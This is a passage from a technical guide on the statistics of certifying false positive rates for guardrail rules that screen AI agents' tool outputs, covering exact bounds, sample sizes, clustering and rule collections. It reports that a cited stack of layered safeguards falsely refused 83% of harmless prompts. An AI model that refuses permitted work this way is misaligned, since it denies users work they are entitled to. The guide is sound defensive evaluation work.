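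The complaint is accurate in that the bound is usually more cautious than it needs to be. Firings come in whole numbers, so the bound moves in steps, and the risk that it falls below the true rate is usually under 5%. With 500 samples, the lowest bound the method can give is 0.597%, so the bound is never too low for a rule with a true rate of 0.3%. For a rule at 0.9%, it is too low in about 1% of tests. The method guarantees only that this risk is at most 5% whatever the true rate, and the average risk is lower.

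Recent advice on evaluating AI systems agrees with the critics. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often each kind of interval contained the model's true accuracy. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap interval also fell below 95%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and call the exact interval too wide. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a larger set of simulations and settled on the Wilson interval for single pass-or-fail scores on 15 to 100 items. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items.

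This is sound advice for comparing models, but the simulations behind it don't show that it holds for guardrail rules. In their basic experiment, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%, so only about one in a hundred was below 1%, the range that contains the false positive rates of nearly all usable rules. An interval can perform well on average from 0% to 100% and still perform badly near 0%. They also counted intervals that missed the true value on either side, whereas a certificate is false only if its upper bound is below the true rate.

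The methods can be compared directly for a clean test on 500 samples.

| Method | One-sided 95% limit | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or bootstrap | 0% | 0% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.383% | 0.501% |
| Wilson | 0.538% | 0.762% |
| Uniform prior | 0.596% | 0.734% |
| Exact | 0.597% | 0.735% |

At zero firings, the two-sided Wilson limit is higher than the exact one, even though critics who call the exact interval too wide prefer Wilson. The one-sided Wilson limit is lower than the exact one, but it breaks the guarantee. A rule with a true rate of 0.55% has a 6.3% chance of zero firings, and the tester would then report a limit of 0.538%, which is below the true rate. With the Jeffreys limit, a rule with a true rate of 0.4% would get a limit below its true rate in 13.5% of tests.

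After 500 samples with no false positives, the exact one-sided (Clopper-Pearson) bound is 0.597%. No method can report a lower limit and still guarantee, for every possible true rate, that its limit is too low at most 5% of the time. Suppose a method reported a lower limit L. A rule with a true rate between L and 0.597% has more than a 5% chance of producing no false positives in 500 samples, and each time it did, the reported limit would be too low. The exact bound is therefore the right choice for a certificate, whose users rely on the guarantee without knowing the true rate. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which certifies how reliably AI agents complete their tasks, uses the Clopper-Pearson limit and proves that its guarantee holds for every sample size and every true rate.

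The uniform prior comes so close to keeping the chance of error within 5% that the choice hardly matters in practice. For true false positive rates between 0.596% and 0.597%, the chance of error is slightly above 5%.

### Reading the result

A rule that never fires on n benign samples can still have a false positive rate above zero. Smith and colleagues learned this when the daughter of one of them tested positive in a newborn screening program for a disorder that affects perhaps one child in 250,000. The program had already tested about 13,000 newborns without a positive result. Follow-up tests showed that the girl was healthy, so hers was the program's first false positive. The earlier results had not ruled this out, because the rule of three put the upper bound on the false positive rate at 3/13,000, or about one in 4,300.

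The opposite mistake is to treat the ceiling as an estimate. For example, under drug regulators' guidance, companies use the rule of three to assign a frequency to a side effect that never appeared in a drug's trials and that doctors reported only after launch. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make the side effect look more common than it is.

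Using the ceiling in further calculations can also make an alarm seem less credible than the evidence warrants. Winkler and colleagues calculated the probability that the newborn was really ill. It is 100% if the false positive rate is zero, as observed, 1.8% at the rule-of-three limit, and 5.3% at the average rate under their informative prior. The limit is a conservative figure for the false positive rate, but using it here is risky because it understates the chance that a child needs treatment. The same problem affects the company's alarms. At the ceiling of 0.6%, only about 0.17% of them would be real, and a reviewer who took that for the expected share might stop checking them. The company should use the ceiling to check its alarm budget and a separate estimate to judge how credible an alarm is.

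Tuyl and colleagues correct a further misreading of 3/n. The 3 is an upper limit on the average number of events in a future set of trials, not on the number in any one set. If the rule's true rate were equal to the bound, it would fire three times on average in the next 500 harmless events, and more than three times in about 35% of such sets. Four false positives in the next 500 events would therefore not show that the certificate is wrong.

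## How many benign samples are needed

A team that has chosen its limit can run the calculation of the bound backwards and solve for the number of samples. If p is the limit and the test allows no firings, the smallest sufficient n is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

rounded up. The company's limit of 0.01% therefore calls for 29,956 benign events without a single firing, sixty times the 500 it has. Its agents produce that many in about two and a half hours, though somebody would still have to make sure they were harmless.

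### Allowing one or two firings

A test that fails on a single firing needs the fewest samples, but it is also the most likely to reject acceptable rules. Factories have long used a more general version. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, describes an acceptance plan by two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c. The inspector accepts a batch if at most c of the n sampled items are defective. For guardrail rules, the batch is the stream of harmless events, and a defective item is an event on which at least one rule fires.

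If c = 1 or 2 firings are allowed, n must be large enough that a collection with a false positive rate exactly at the limit p would produce c or fewer firings at most 5% of the time. This requires about 4.7/p samples for c = 1 and 6.3/p for c = 2.

| Limit | No firings allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

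Published tables do not always agree with these sizes. FDA's *Sampling Plans*, which US inspectors use to review the records of medical device makers, requires 72 records to show a failure rate below 5% when no failures are allowed. This matches the two-sided bound, while the one-sided bound requires only 59. A team that borrows a table should check which bound it uses.

Many existing test sets are large enough for a 1% limit but too small for a 0.1% limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the same arithmetic to eight sets of prompts for testing the safety of AI models. Seven had at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% limit. The largest had 2,100, so none reached the 2,995 needed for 0.1%.

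Very low limits can sometimes be certified with fewer samples. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) notes that certifying a failure probability of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion clean runs. It proposes proving by logical analysis that most inputs cannot cause a failure, and sampling only from the rest. This approach suits text patterns well, because a rule that requires the word "ignore" cannot fire on an event without it. Suppose the company could show that none of its 400 rules can match 90% of its harmless events, perhaps because they are bare numbers or short confirmations. The remaining 10% could then have a false positive rate of 0.1% without exceeding the overall limit of 0.01%, and 2,995 samples from that part would be enough. The saving depends on the 90% figure being right, which a program can check by counting such events in the logs.

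### The chance that a good collection passes

All the plans in one row of the table give the same protection against a bad collection. They differ in how they treat a good one. With a limit of 1%, the chances of passing are:

| True rate | None in 300 | At most one in 473 | At most two in 628 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

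The test that allows no firings rejects a collection about a quarter of the time even when its true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. At 0.5%, half the limit, it rejects almost four collections in five. Engineers call the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. The 95% guarantee controls only the consumer's risk, so a team that plans only for that guarantee can easily spend weeks on a test it was always likely to fail.

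To pass 95% of the time, a collection needs a true rate about 58 times below the limit if no firings are allowed, 13 times if one is allowed, and 8 times if two are allowed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on testing AI systems, considers a harder case, in which the designers expect the true failure rate to be about half the limit and want to control the risks of both wrongly passing and wrongly failing a system. For a limit of 1% and a 5% risk of each error, they would need about 3,140 samples, more than ten times the 299 in the smallest plan, and could allow up to 22 firings.

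The choice of plan depends on what the team already believes about its rules. If earlier logs suggest that the collection almost never misfires, the plan with no firings is fine. If they suggest a false positive rate closer to the limit, repairing the worst rules first is probably less work than gathering thousands of samples to show that the collection barely meets it.

A team that allows one firing can still remove the rule that caused it. Removing the rule, or narrowing it so that it fires on fewer events, cannot raise the collection's false positive rate, so the certificate still holds. It is still the certificate for one firing, though, so the team cannot delete the rule and then report a clean test.

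### Proving a limit and estimating a rate

Showing that a false positive rate is below 0.1% is much easier than estimating it. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives a planning rule for estimating the rate. Berlin's team at Cisco often retrains its attack detectors and wants a given threshold to flag the same share of harmless traffic after each update, so it needs an estimate of the rate.

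The rule starts from the usual 95% margin of error, rounded to two standard errors:

2 · √(p(1 − p) / n) ≈ 2 · √(p / n)

because 1 − p is nearly 1 at low rates. If the team wants this margin to be no more than a fraction r of the rate itself, it sets 2 · √(p / n) equal to r · p and solves:

n = 4 / (r² · p)

For an estimate within ±50%, r is 0.5 and n is 16/p. Berlin's table of sample sizes includes these rows. The last column, which is not in the original, gives the number of clean samples that would prove a limit at the same rate.

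| Rate | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% | Clean samples to prove a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 | 29,956 |

The relative precision of the estimate depends on the number of false positives observed. If the false positive rate is p, a test with 16/p benign samples produces 16 false positives on average. That count typically varies by about its square root, which is 4, so two standard errors are 8, or 50% of the count. Reducing two standard errors to 10% of the count takes about 400 false positives, however low the rate is.

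The rule relies on the normal approximation, which is still a little rough at 16 firings. The exact two-sided interval for that count runs from 43% below the estimate to 62% above it. Berlin recommends the exact method for computing the interval and keeps the rule for planning, which seems right. In its blog post on the method, Cisco gives product teams the 16/p version and warns that low rates need much more benign data than one would expect.

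Berlin checked the method on a public set of credit card transactions, using 59,706 legitimate ones to set the thresholds. At the threshold meant to flag 0.01%, the detector flagged 13 of 139,315 other legitimate transactions, or 0.0093%. This is about 7% below the target, but the closeness is partly luck, since the exact interval runs from 0.0050% to 0.0160%. The result would not certify a limit of 0.01%, because the one-sided upper bound for 13 firings is about 0.0148%. Certifying that limit with a test of this size would have required seven firings or fewer. The designers wanted the detector to flag about one legitimate transaction in 10,000, and it does, but a test can't be expected to show that a detector's rate is below a limit when the rate is about equal to it.

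The company can switch on blocking once it has proved that the rule's false positive rate is below its limit. To judge alarms, it also needs a separate estimate of that rate. If the rate is 0.01%, the estimate would take about 160,000 harmless events, or roughly half a day of the company's traffic.

### Retries on new samples

When the plan allows no firings, the team can stop at the first one, because the collection has already failed and the remaining samples cannot change that. The chance of passing is still (1 − p)^n, so stopping early doesn't weaken the guarantee. The FDA lets its inspectors stop a review early in the same way, but warns that they then learn less about how common the problem is and may miss other problems. Likewise, a security team that stops at sample 40 won't find out which other rules would have misfired on the remaining samples.

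Trying again is different. Suppose a collection sits exactly at the limit, so that it has a 5% chance of passing. The team draws new samples after each failure and makes up to five attempts. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6%

A report that mentions only the successful attempt would still claim 95% confidence, although a collection at the limit had nearly one chance in four of earning it. The same happens if the team edits the rules between attempts and the edits don't help. If they do help, the later version deserves its better chance, but the test result alone doesn't distinguish a repaired collection from a lucky one. (Trying again on the same samples is worse still, because the edits can then fit those particular samples.)

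The standard correction divides the 5% among the attempts. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes it for software that must meet several error limits at once, where it appears as a Bonferroni allocation fixed in advance. With five attempts, each may have an error allowance of 1%, so the sample size for a clean test becomes

n = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p

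Certifying a false positive rate limit of 1% then requires 459 samples per attempt instead of 299. A limit of 0.1% requires 4,603, and Kaur gives the same number for holding the error at 1%.

Teams seldom know beforehand how many attempts they will need, so they can give half of the 5% allowance to the first attempt, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, which keeps the total from exceeding 5%. For a 1% limit on the false positive rate, the first attempt then takes 368 samples, and each later one takes about 70 more than the one before. The scheme adds fairly few samples, but the team has to count every attempt, including those abandoned halfway because a rule had fired.

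Adding samples to a failed test is also a retry. A team might start with 300 samples and, after one firing, extend the test to 473 because the table allows one firing there, then to 628 after a second. Each step looks legitimate by itself, but together they give a collection with a true rate of 1% about a 9% chance of passing. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control software trained by trial and error, suggests adding samples only while certification still looks feasible. That is safe if the team fixes the final plan beforehand, say at most two firings in 628, and uses the early results only to give up. To declare success early as well, the team needs bounds that stay valid however often it checks the results, and those require more samples. Such bounds matter mainly for continuous checking on live traffic.

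### Samples that share a source

All of these sizes count independent samples, and a benign corpus usually contains fewer of those than it has files, because samples from one session or template tend to set off the same rules. The usual correction, from survey research, is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the average number of samples per group, such as a session or a template, and ρ is the correlation between samples in the same group. If ρ is 0, the samples are independent and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, a rule fires on all samples in a group or on none, and the design effect is m. The effective sample size is the number of samples divided by the design effect, which is the number of independent samples that would carry about as much information.

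Liu's 339 benign tool outputs came from 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task. For a rule that fired on none of them, the usual calculation gives an upper bound of 0.9%. If ρ is 0.5, which is only an assumption here, the design effect is 1 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, which reduces the effective sample size to about 151 and raises the bound to about 2%.

The correlation within a group depends heavily on the kind of group. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it for tests of language models. It was about 0.74 between variants of one mathematics template, but only about 0.03 between programming tasks from one code repository. Scores on a test of 100 mathematics problems varied by 9.2 percentage points from one draw to the next when the problems came from 10 templates, and by 2.7 when they came from 100. These correlations concern whether a model solves a problem, so the figures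 don't apply to guardrail rules, but samples from one template are probably still more correlated than samples from a looser group.

Large groups can substantially reduce the effective sample size even when the correlation within them is small. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on a benchmark with about 859 questions in each subject. The median correlation within a subject was 0.001, but the design effect was still almost 2. The correlation was much higher, about 0.9, in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment that has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. As a result, the whole benchmark had an effective size of only about 130 questions.

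Adding more samples from the same group soon stops helping, because a group's effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.5, a session with a thousand outputs is worth at most two independent samples. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports this pattern in a test where a language model judged the same answer ten times. On one benchmark, the ten verdicts were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones.

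A clean test can't be used to estimate its own ρ, because there are no firings to check for clustering. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) addresses the same problem in US health surveys. When a survey records no events, the estimated variance is zero and the effective sample size is undefined, so the standard uses the plain sample size and requires a statistician to review the figure before publication.

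A team could borrow ρ from elsewhere, as Qiu does. Using 15 pilot questions, Qiu predicted to within a few percent how much more the scores would vary with 10 templates than with 100, after accounting for the limited stock of templates. For guardrails, the obvious source is a rule that does misfire on similar traffic, but a correlation measured on one rule may be quite wrong for another. In Liu's data, an early detector from ProtectAI flagged 12 outputs, each in a different task. Meta's Prompt Guard 1 flagged 108 outputs in 52 tasks, whereas independent flags would have been spread over about 70.

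Kaur adds that the exact bound assumes a whole number of independent trials, so using an effective sample size in it is only a rough method. A beta-binomial model, which lets the false positive rate vary from group to group, is sounder. For the 339 outputs with ρ = 0.5 and three or four outputs per task, that model gives a bound of about 1.6% instead of 2%, so the rough method is more cautious in this case. Both figures depend on the assumed value of ρ.

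### Counting sessions instead

A safer method is to sample whole sessions and count those in which any rule fires, which avoids the need for ρ. If no rule fired in any of Liu's 97 tasks, the upper bound would be 3.0% of tasks. The design effect also gives 97 effective samples when ρ is 1, so counting sessions is equivalent to assuming worst-case clustering.

The 3.0% limit is higher than 0.9%, but it applies to stopped tasks, which can be many times more frequent than flagged events. The company's budget of 30 stopped tasks a day in 10,000 sessions is 0.3% of sessions, and showing that a rule stays within it takes 998 clean sessions. At 30 events each, these contain about 30,000 events, roughly as many as the per-event plan required. Testing by session lets the team bound the rate of stopped tasks, which users notice, without assuming how firings cluster within a session.

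If the company's existing 500 samples came from 17 sessions and ρ were 0.5, their effective size would be about 32 and the bound would be about 9% instead of 0.6%. The 0.6% bound would hold if the team had drawn one event from each of 500 sessions. When labelling is the main expense, spreading the samples over as many sessions as possible is the cheapest way to tighten the bound.

Sessions can also depend on each other. Liu's 97 tasks run in four simulated settings, such as a bank and an office workspace, so different tasks may read the same records, and there may be fewer than 97 independent samples. A scheduled job that runs every night produces hundreds of nearly identical sessions. The team should count and randomly draw the largest units within which samples resemble each other, whether those are sessions, templates, users or scheduled jobs.

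It has to record that unit for every sample during the test. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) recalculated bounds for published intrusion detectors. One detector had no false positives in 442 benign samples, which would give an upper bound of 0.675% on its false positive rate. The paper presents such bounds as conditional on independent samples, because nobody can correct for dependence afterwards from the published totals.

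## From single rules to the whole collection

A rule that fires on one harmless event in a thousand might be tolerable by itself. But the company in the running example has 400 rules, and the rate that matters to its users is the collection false positive rate, the share of harmless events on which at least one rule fires.

### How small rates add up

Suppose each of the 400 rules has a false positive rate of 0.1%. If no two rules fire on the same harmless event, their rates add up, and the collection flags 40% of harmless events. Any overlap lowers this figure, because a harmless event that sets off several rules counts as only one false positive. The sum of the rules' rates is therefore an upper limit on the collection's rate, known as the union bound.

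If the rules fire independently of each other, the collection's rate is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^400 = 33%

and if they all fire on the same events, it is 0.1%. Knowing each rule's rate exactly still leaves the collection's rate anywhere from 0.1% to 40%.

For independent rules with small false positive rates, the chance that at least one rule flags a harmless event depends almost entirely on the sum of the rates. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, shows this for systems that compare people with long lists of suspicious attributes. The number of chance matches per person approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, even if the attributes have quite different rates. The chance of at least one match is then about 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the sum of the rates. Pollanen's main example has 1,000 attributes that each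 match 0.5% of innocent people, so λ is 5. Similarly, 1,000 independent rules with this rate would flag about 99.3% of harmless events.

Pollanen's system raises an alert only when at least 15 attributes match, which happens for 0.023% of innocent people. A guardrail could similarly act only when at least two rules fire. For the 400 independent rules, this would cut the collection's false positive rate from 33% to about 6%, but the guardrail would miss every attack that only one rule matches.

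One bad rule can also produce more false positives than hundreds of good ones combined. CloneGuard's *Evaluation Methodology* describes tests of a guardrail for coding agents. Some of the guardrail's rules look for suspicious sequences of tool calls. On 208,127 harmless sessions, one of these rules fired once and another five times. A third, which looks for a write to a build file followed by a build command, fired in 15.8% of sessions, or about 33,000. CloneGuard enforces the first two rules and keeps the third advisory only.

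With real rules, the team knows only upper bounds on the false positive rates, not the rates themselves. A rule that flags none of 500 benign samples has an upper bound of 0.6%, so the bounds for 400 such rules add up to 240%. This total is useless as a limit because no collection can flag more than 100% of events. Even if the rules are assumed to be independent, the upper bound for the collection is still 91%.

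The evidence is better than adding the limits suggests, because none of the 400 rules fired during the test. Suppose every rule had a false positive rate of 0.6%. If the rules mostly fired on the same events, the collection's rate would be close to 0.6%. If they mostly fired on different events, at least one would almost certainly have fired during the test.

### Testing the collection as one unit

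The team can treat the whole collection as one rule that fires on an event whenever any of its members does. It runs all the rules on one fresh test set and counts each event once if at least one rule fires. This count follows the binomial distribution, so the exact bound still applies. If the rules flag none of 500 events, the upper bound on the collection's false positive rate is 0.597%, regardless of how many rules it contains.

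The company ran all 400 rules on the same 500 samples, so its result supports this limit, provided the samples were fresh and the team had not discarded any rule for firing on them. The limit also applies to each rule individually, because no rule can fire on more events than the whole collection does.

However, the chance of passing falls as the number of rules grows. Suppose the 400 rules are independent and each fires on one harmless event in 100,000. Each rule alone would pass a gate of 500 samples 99.5% of the time. The whole collection would fire on 0.4% of harmless events and pass only 13.5% of the time. A team with a large collection of good rules may well see a firing, and should plan for one or two.

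Testing the assembled collection also catches interactions that separate tests miss. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) stacked seven safeguards around a language model, including filters, a guard model and a system prompt that encourages refusals. They first measured how often each safeguard alone falsely refused harmless prompts. The highest rate was 39%, and combining the separate results gave 60%. The assembled stack refused 83%, slightly more than the 81% expected under independence.

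If every safeguard had checked the same unchanged input, the combined result could not have exceeded the union of the individual results in this way. The excess probably arose because some safeguards alter the prompt, so later ones check different text. Patterns that only read an event don't affect each other, so their combined results are exact. But if a guardrail masks secrets or rewrites tool outputs before later rules inspect them, the team has to test the whole sequence as deployed.

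### Separate test sets

Rules often arrive one at a time, each with its own test. Suppose every one of m rules has its own fresh set of n harmless samples, drawn independently of the others, and no rule fires on its set. If the rules' false positive rates are p₁ to pₘ, the chance of this result is

(1 − p₁)^n · (1 − p₂)^n · … · (1 − pₘ)^n

Because 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p), the product is at most

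e^(−n · S), where S = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

If S were above 2.996/n, this chance would be below 5%. The team can therefore report with 95% confidence that S, the sum of all the rates, is at most about 3/n. For n = 500 this limit is 0.599%, and it also applies to the collection's rate, which by the union bound cannot exceed S. As before, the argument requires that the team kept every rule it tested.

A clean test on one shared set doesn't limit the sum in this way. If a collection consists of 400 copies of a single rule with a false positive rate of 0.5%, there is an 8% chance that they all pass a shared set of 500 benign samples, although their rates add up to 200%. The collection's overall rate, which is what users notice, would still be 0.5%.

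Testing a collection of rules on separate sets takes many benign samples. All three arrangements below assume that no rule fired, and the last column uses the company's 300,000 events a day.

| Arrangement for 400 rules | Samples needed | Limit on the collection's rate | Wrongful blocks a day at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules on the same 500 | 500 | 0.597% | 1,790 |
| Each rule on its own 500 | 200,000 | 0.599% | 1,800 |
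| All rules on all 200,000 | 200,000 | 0.0015% | 4.5 |

If the rule authors had pooled their samples, the company would have had enough evidence for its budget of 30 wrongful blocks a day. Running a pattern on more text takes very little compute, so a team that still has the old test sets should run every rule on each one that is still fresh for that rule.

Real test sets often overlap only partly, for example because the benign corpus grew while authors were adding rules. The 3/n limit on the collection's rate still holds if each rule ran on at least n of the independently drawn samples and nobody chose the samples to suit the rule. If a rule fires on some kind of event, the test had at least n chances to draw that kind of event and record the firing, because the rule ran on at least n samples. Summed over all such kinds of events, the expected number of samples with a recorded firing is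 at least n times the collection's rate. The probability of a clean result is then at most e^(−n × collection rate), as in the proof above.

### Series systems in reliability engineering

Engineers have worked on this problem since at least the 1950s, because testing the parts of a missile or a power network is often much cheaper than testing the whole. A series system fails if any component fails. A rule collection has the same structure, with rules as components, harmless events as tests and false positives as failures.

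*Statistical Reliability Engineering* (Gnedenko, Pavlov and Ushakov) credits the main result for tests without failures to Mirnyi and Solovyev (1964). If component i passed Nᵢ tests, the limit for the system depends only on the smallest Nᵢ. The book explains this by imagining that the tested components are assembled into complete systems. If the component with the fewest tests passed 500, there are enough components for 500 systems, none of which would have failed. Extra components of other types don't make it possible to assemble more systems.

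For the company, this means one poorly tested rule can set the limit for the whole collection. If 399 rules each passed on 500 samples of their own and the last one passed on only 100, the limit rises from 0.6% to 3%. The engineers' result assumes that components fail independently, and gives 0.597% for sets of 500. The proof in the previous subsection does not need this assumption and gives 0.599%, so allowing for any kind of overlap raises the limit by only 0.002 percentage points.

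Gnedenko and colleagues extend the result to systems with several identical parts. A session of 30 independent events is such a system. After 500 clean events, their formula, 1 − 0.05^(30/500), gives the familiar limit of 16.5% of sessions interrupted.

When some components have failed, engineers commonly use the Lindström-Madden method. Michalowicz (1984), in *Calculation of Lower Confidence Bounds on System Reliability*, sets it out for the fuzing systems of weapons:

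1. Multiply the components' observed success rates to estimate the system's reliability.
2. Take the smallest number of tests on any component as the number of system tests.
3. Multiply that number by the estimated failure rate to get an equivalent number of failures.
4. Apply the ordinary binomial bound to these two numbers.

In Michalowicz's example, three components have 25, 50 and 63 tests, and the system's estimated reliability is 96%. This is equivalent to one failure in 25 tests, which gives a lower limit on reliability of 85.3% at 90% confidence. If one of the company's 400 rules had fired once on its own set of 500, the method would treat the whole collection as having fired once in 500, with an upper bound of 0.945%.

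*Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems* (Harris and Soms, 1980) proves that the method is conservative under the usual ways of ranking test results, and exact when the equivalent number of failures is a whole number. In one example, three components are tested 10, 12 and 30 times, and the second fails three times. The method gives a reliability limit of 0.500, while the best possible limit is between 0.500 and 0.525.

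These results again assume independent components. A team with separate test sets of equal size can avoid the assumption by pooling its counts. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, proved that at 95 percent confidence the exact upper bound also holds for the average of unequal rates, unless all samples but one produced a firing. Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, derive the same bound differently. If each of 400 rules is checked on its own 500 samples and only one of the 200,000 checks fires, the bound on the average rate is 0.00237%. Multiplying by 400 gives a bound of 0.949% on the sum of the rates, which the collection's rate cannot exceed. These checks cover 200,000 different events, whereas checking all 400 rules on the same 500 samples would cover only 500.

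Much of this work builds on a general method that Buehler published in 1957. The analyst ranks all possible test results from best to worst. The limit is then the lowest system reliability at which the chance of a result at least as good as the observed one exceeds the allowed chance of error. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, gives an example with two components, one that passed six tests and one that passed eight. At 90 percent confidence, Buehler's method puts the system's reliability at 68.1% or more. Multiplying separate limits for each component gives only 41.7%.

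The gap grows with the number of rules. For 400 rules with 500 clean samples each, the separate limits would allow a false positive rate of 99.9% for the whole collection, while the joint calculation gives a limit of 0.6%.

Buehler's limit usually has no simple formula once failures occur, so a computer has to search for the worst case. Li warns that stopping the search early gives a limit that is too favorable. In the two-component example, stopping at a reliability of 72.25% would reduce the true confidence from 90% to at most 88.7%. A security team can avoid the search by running all its rules on one shared test set.

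### When every rule needs its own limit

Sometimes a limit for the whole collection isn't enough. Suppose three noisy rules together flag 40 of the 500 samples. The upper bound for the collection is then about 10%, even though the other 397 rules never fired. If the company publishes its rules as a catalogue for other organizations to choose from, it may prefer to state a limit for each rule.

For one rule that somebody chose before the test, the ordinary bound of 0.6% is valid. A catalogue with 400 such limits is a different matter. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being below the rule's true rate, so on average as many as 20 of them could be wrong. If readers are to rely on all 400 at once, the team needs a Bonferroni correction, as for repeated attempts, but with the error allowance divided among the rules. Each limit then has an allowance of 0.05/400, or 0.0125%, and a rule that never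 fired gets

1 − 0.000125^(1/500) = 1.78%

The union bound justifies this too, since the chance that at least one limit is wrong is at most the sum of the chances that each one is wrong. This holds even if the rules overlap or share test samples.

The number of samples needed for the correction grows slowly with the number of rules. With 400 rules, the team needs 1,500 samples instead of 500 to bring each limit back down to 0.6%, and with 4,000 rules it would need about 1,900. With the original 500 samples, the 400 corrected limits add up to more than 700%, so they can't usefully bound the false positive rate of the whole collection. If no rule flagged any sample in one shared set, the correction is unnecessary, because the collection's limit of 0.6% already applies to each rule.

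### How much the rules overlap

The effective number of rules is a convenient measure of overlap. It is the number of independent rules that would produce the same collection rate. If 400 rules with rates of 0.1% together flagged 10% of harmless events, they would be equivalent to

ln(1 − 0.10) / ln(1 − 0.001) ≈ 105

independent rules. Pollanen links such effective numbers to the corrections for multiple tests in genomics and brain imaging. Even if the company could justify using 105 instead of 400 in its Bonferroni correction, each limit would fall only from 1.8% to 1.5%, so the estimate is hardly worth defending.

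*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) applies a similar count to the attacks that guardrails miss. A layer of 174 patterns combined with one language model judge was equivalent to about two independent layers (1.86 to 2.09), while two language models together were equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.4. Combining guardrails that work differently therefore helps catch attacks, but it also increases false positives. An event is flagged if any layer fires, so layers that make different mistakes flag a larger number of harmless events in total than layers that make the same ones.

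CloneGuard's published figures show both effects. Its developers tested the pattern rules (Tier 0) and a trained classifier (Tier 1.5) on 234 harmless samples of code and documentation. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| | Samples flagged | Share of 234 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 23 | 9.8% |
| Classifier alone | 36 | 15.4% |
| Combined, with complete overlap | 36 | 15.4% |
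| Combined, if independent | 55.5 | 23.7% |
| Combined, with no overlap | 59 | 25.2% |
| Combined, as published | 52 | 22.2% |

According to CloneGuard's *Detection Engine*, any signal that crosses its threshold is enough for a detection, so the combined figure should be the union of the samples each tier flagged. That union must contain between 36 and 59 samples, and the published figure of 52 fits. It implies that both tiers flagged the same seven samples, whereas independent tiers would have shared three or four. Together, the two tiers produce about as many false positives as 1.86 independent tiers would.

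This check could have exposed a wrong figure, but only the results for each sample could prove the figure correct. CloneGuard also has a third signal, which watches sequences of tool calls. It probably had little to detect in separate pieces of text, but if it added any detections, the other two tiers must have overlapped on more than seven samples.

On 185 attack samples, the classifier alone caught 145, and the classifier combined with the patterns caught 149. The patterns therefore caught four more attacks but added 16 false positives. This comparison puts the patterns at a disadvantage because the developers chose attack samples designed to evade detection, but it shows why a team should measure what a layer adds to the others as well as its rate when run alone.

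The combined figure of 22.2% also counts detections rather than blocks. CloneGuard sorts tool calls into safe, suspicious and malicious. With enforcement on, it blocks only malicious calls by default and runs suspicious ones in a sandbox. The developers report that it falsely blocked nine samples, or 3.8%, which gives an upper bound of about 6.6% on the false block rate. A certificate for the collection has to state which of these responses it covers.

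The effect of adding a set of rules depends on which detectors are already running. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports tests in which a language model, fixed rules and a behavioral check could each raise an alarm. With Gemma 4 as the model, the rules caught no further attacks and raised the false positive rate from 11.4% to 16.8%. With Qwen3, which raised fewer false alarms, the rules and the behavioral check caught 59 more attacks but increased the false positive rate from 2.2% to 11.6%.

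### Dividing an alarm budget among rules

If the company splits its budget of 30 wrongful blocks a day equally among the 400 rules, each rule gets 0.075 a day, or about one every 13 days. By the union bound, the collection stays within budget if every rule stays within its share.

Proving this separately for even one rule would take about 12 million clean samples, or 40 days of traffic, whereas proving the 0.01% limit for the whole collection takes 29,956. The company should therefore certify the collection and use the shares only to decide which rules to repair.

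A good rule can exceed its share in one week by chance. With a budget of 0.075 blocks a day, a rule exactly on target has a 41% chance of firing wrongly at least once in a week. If all 400 rules were on target, about 160 would do so. It makes more sense to watch the total and start repairs with the rules that fire most often, because one or two rules may account for nearly all the false positives, as CloneGuard's build rule shows.

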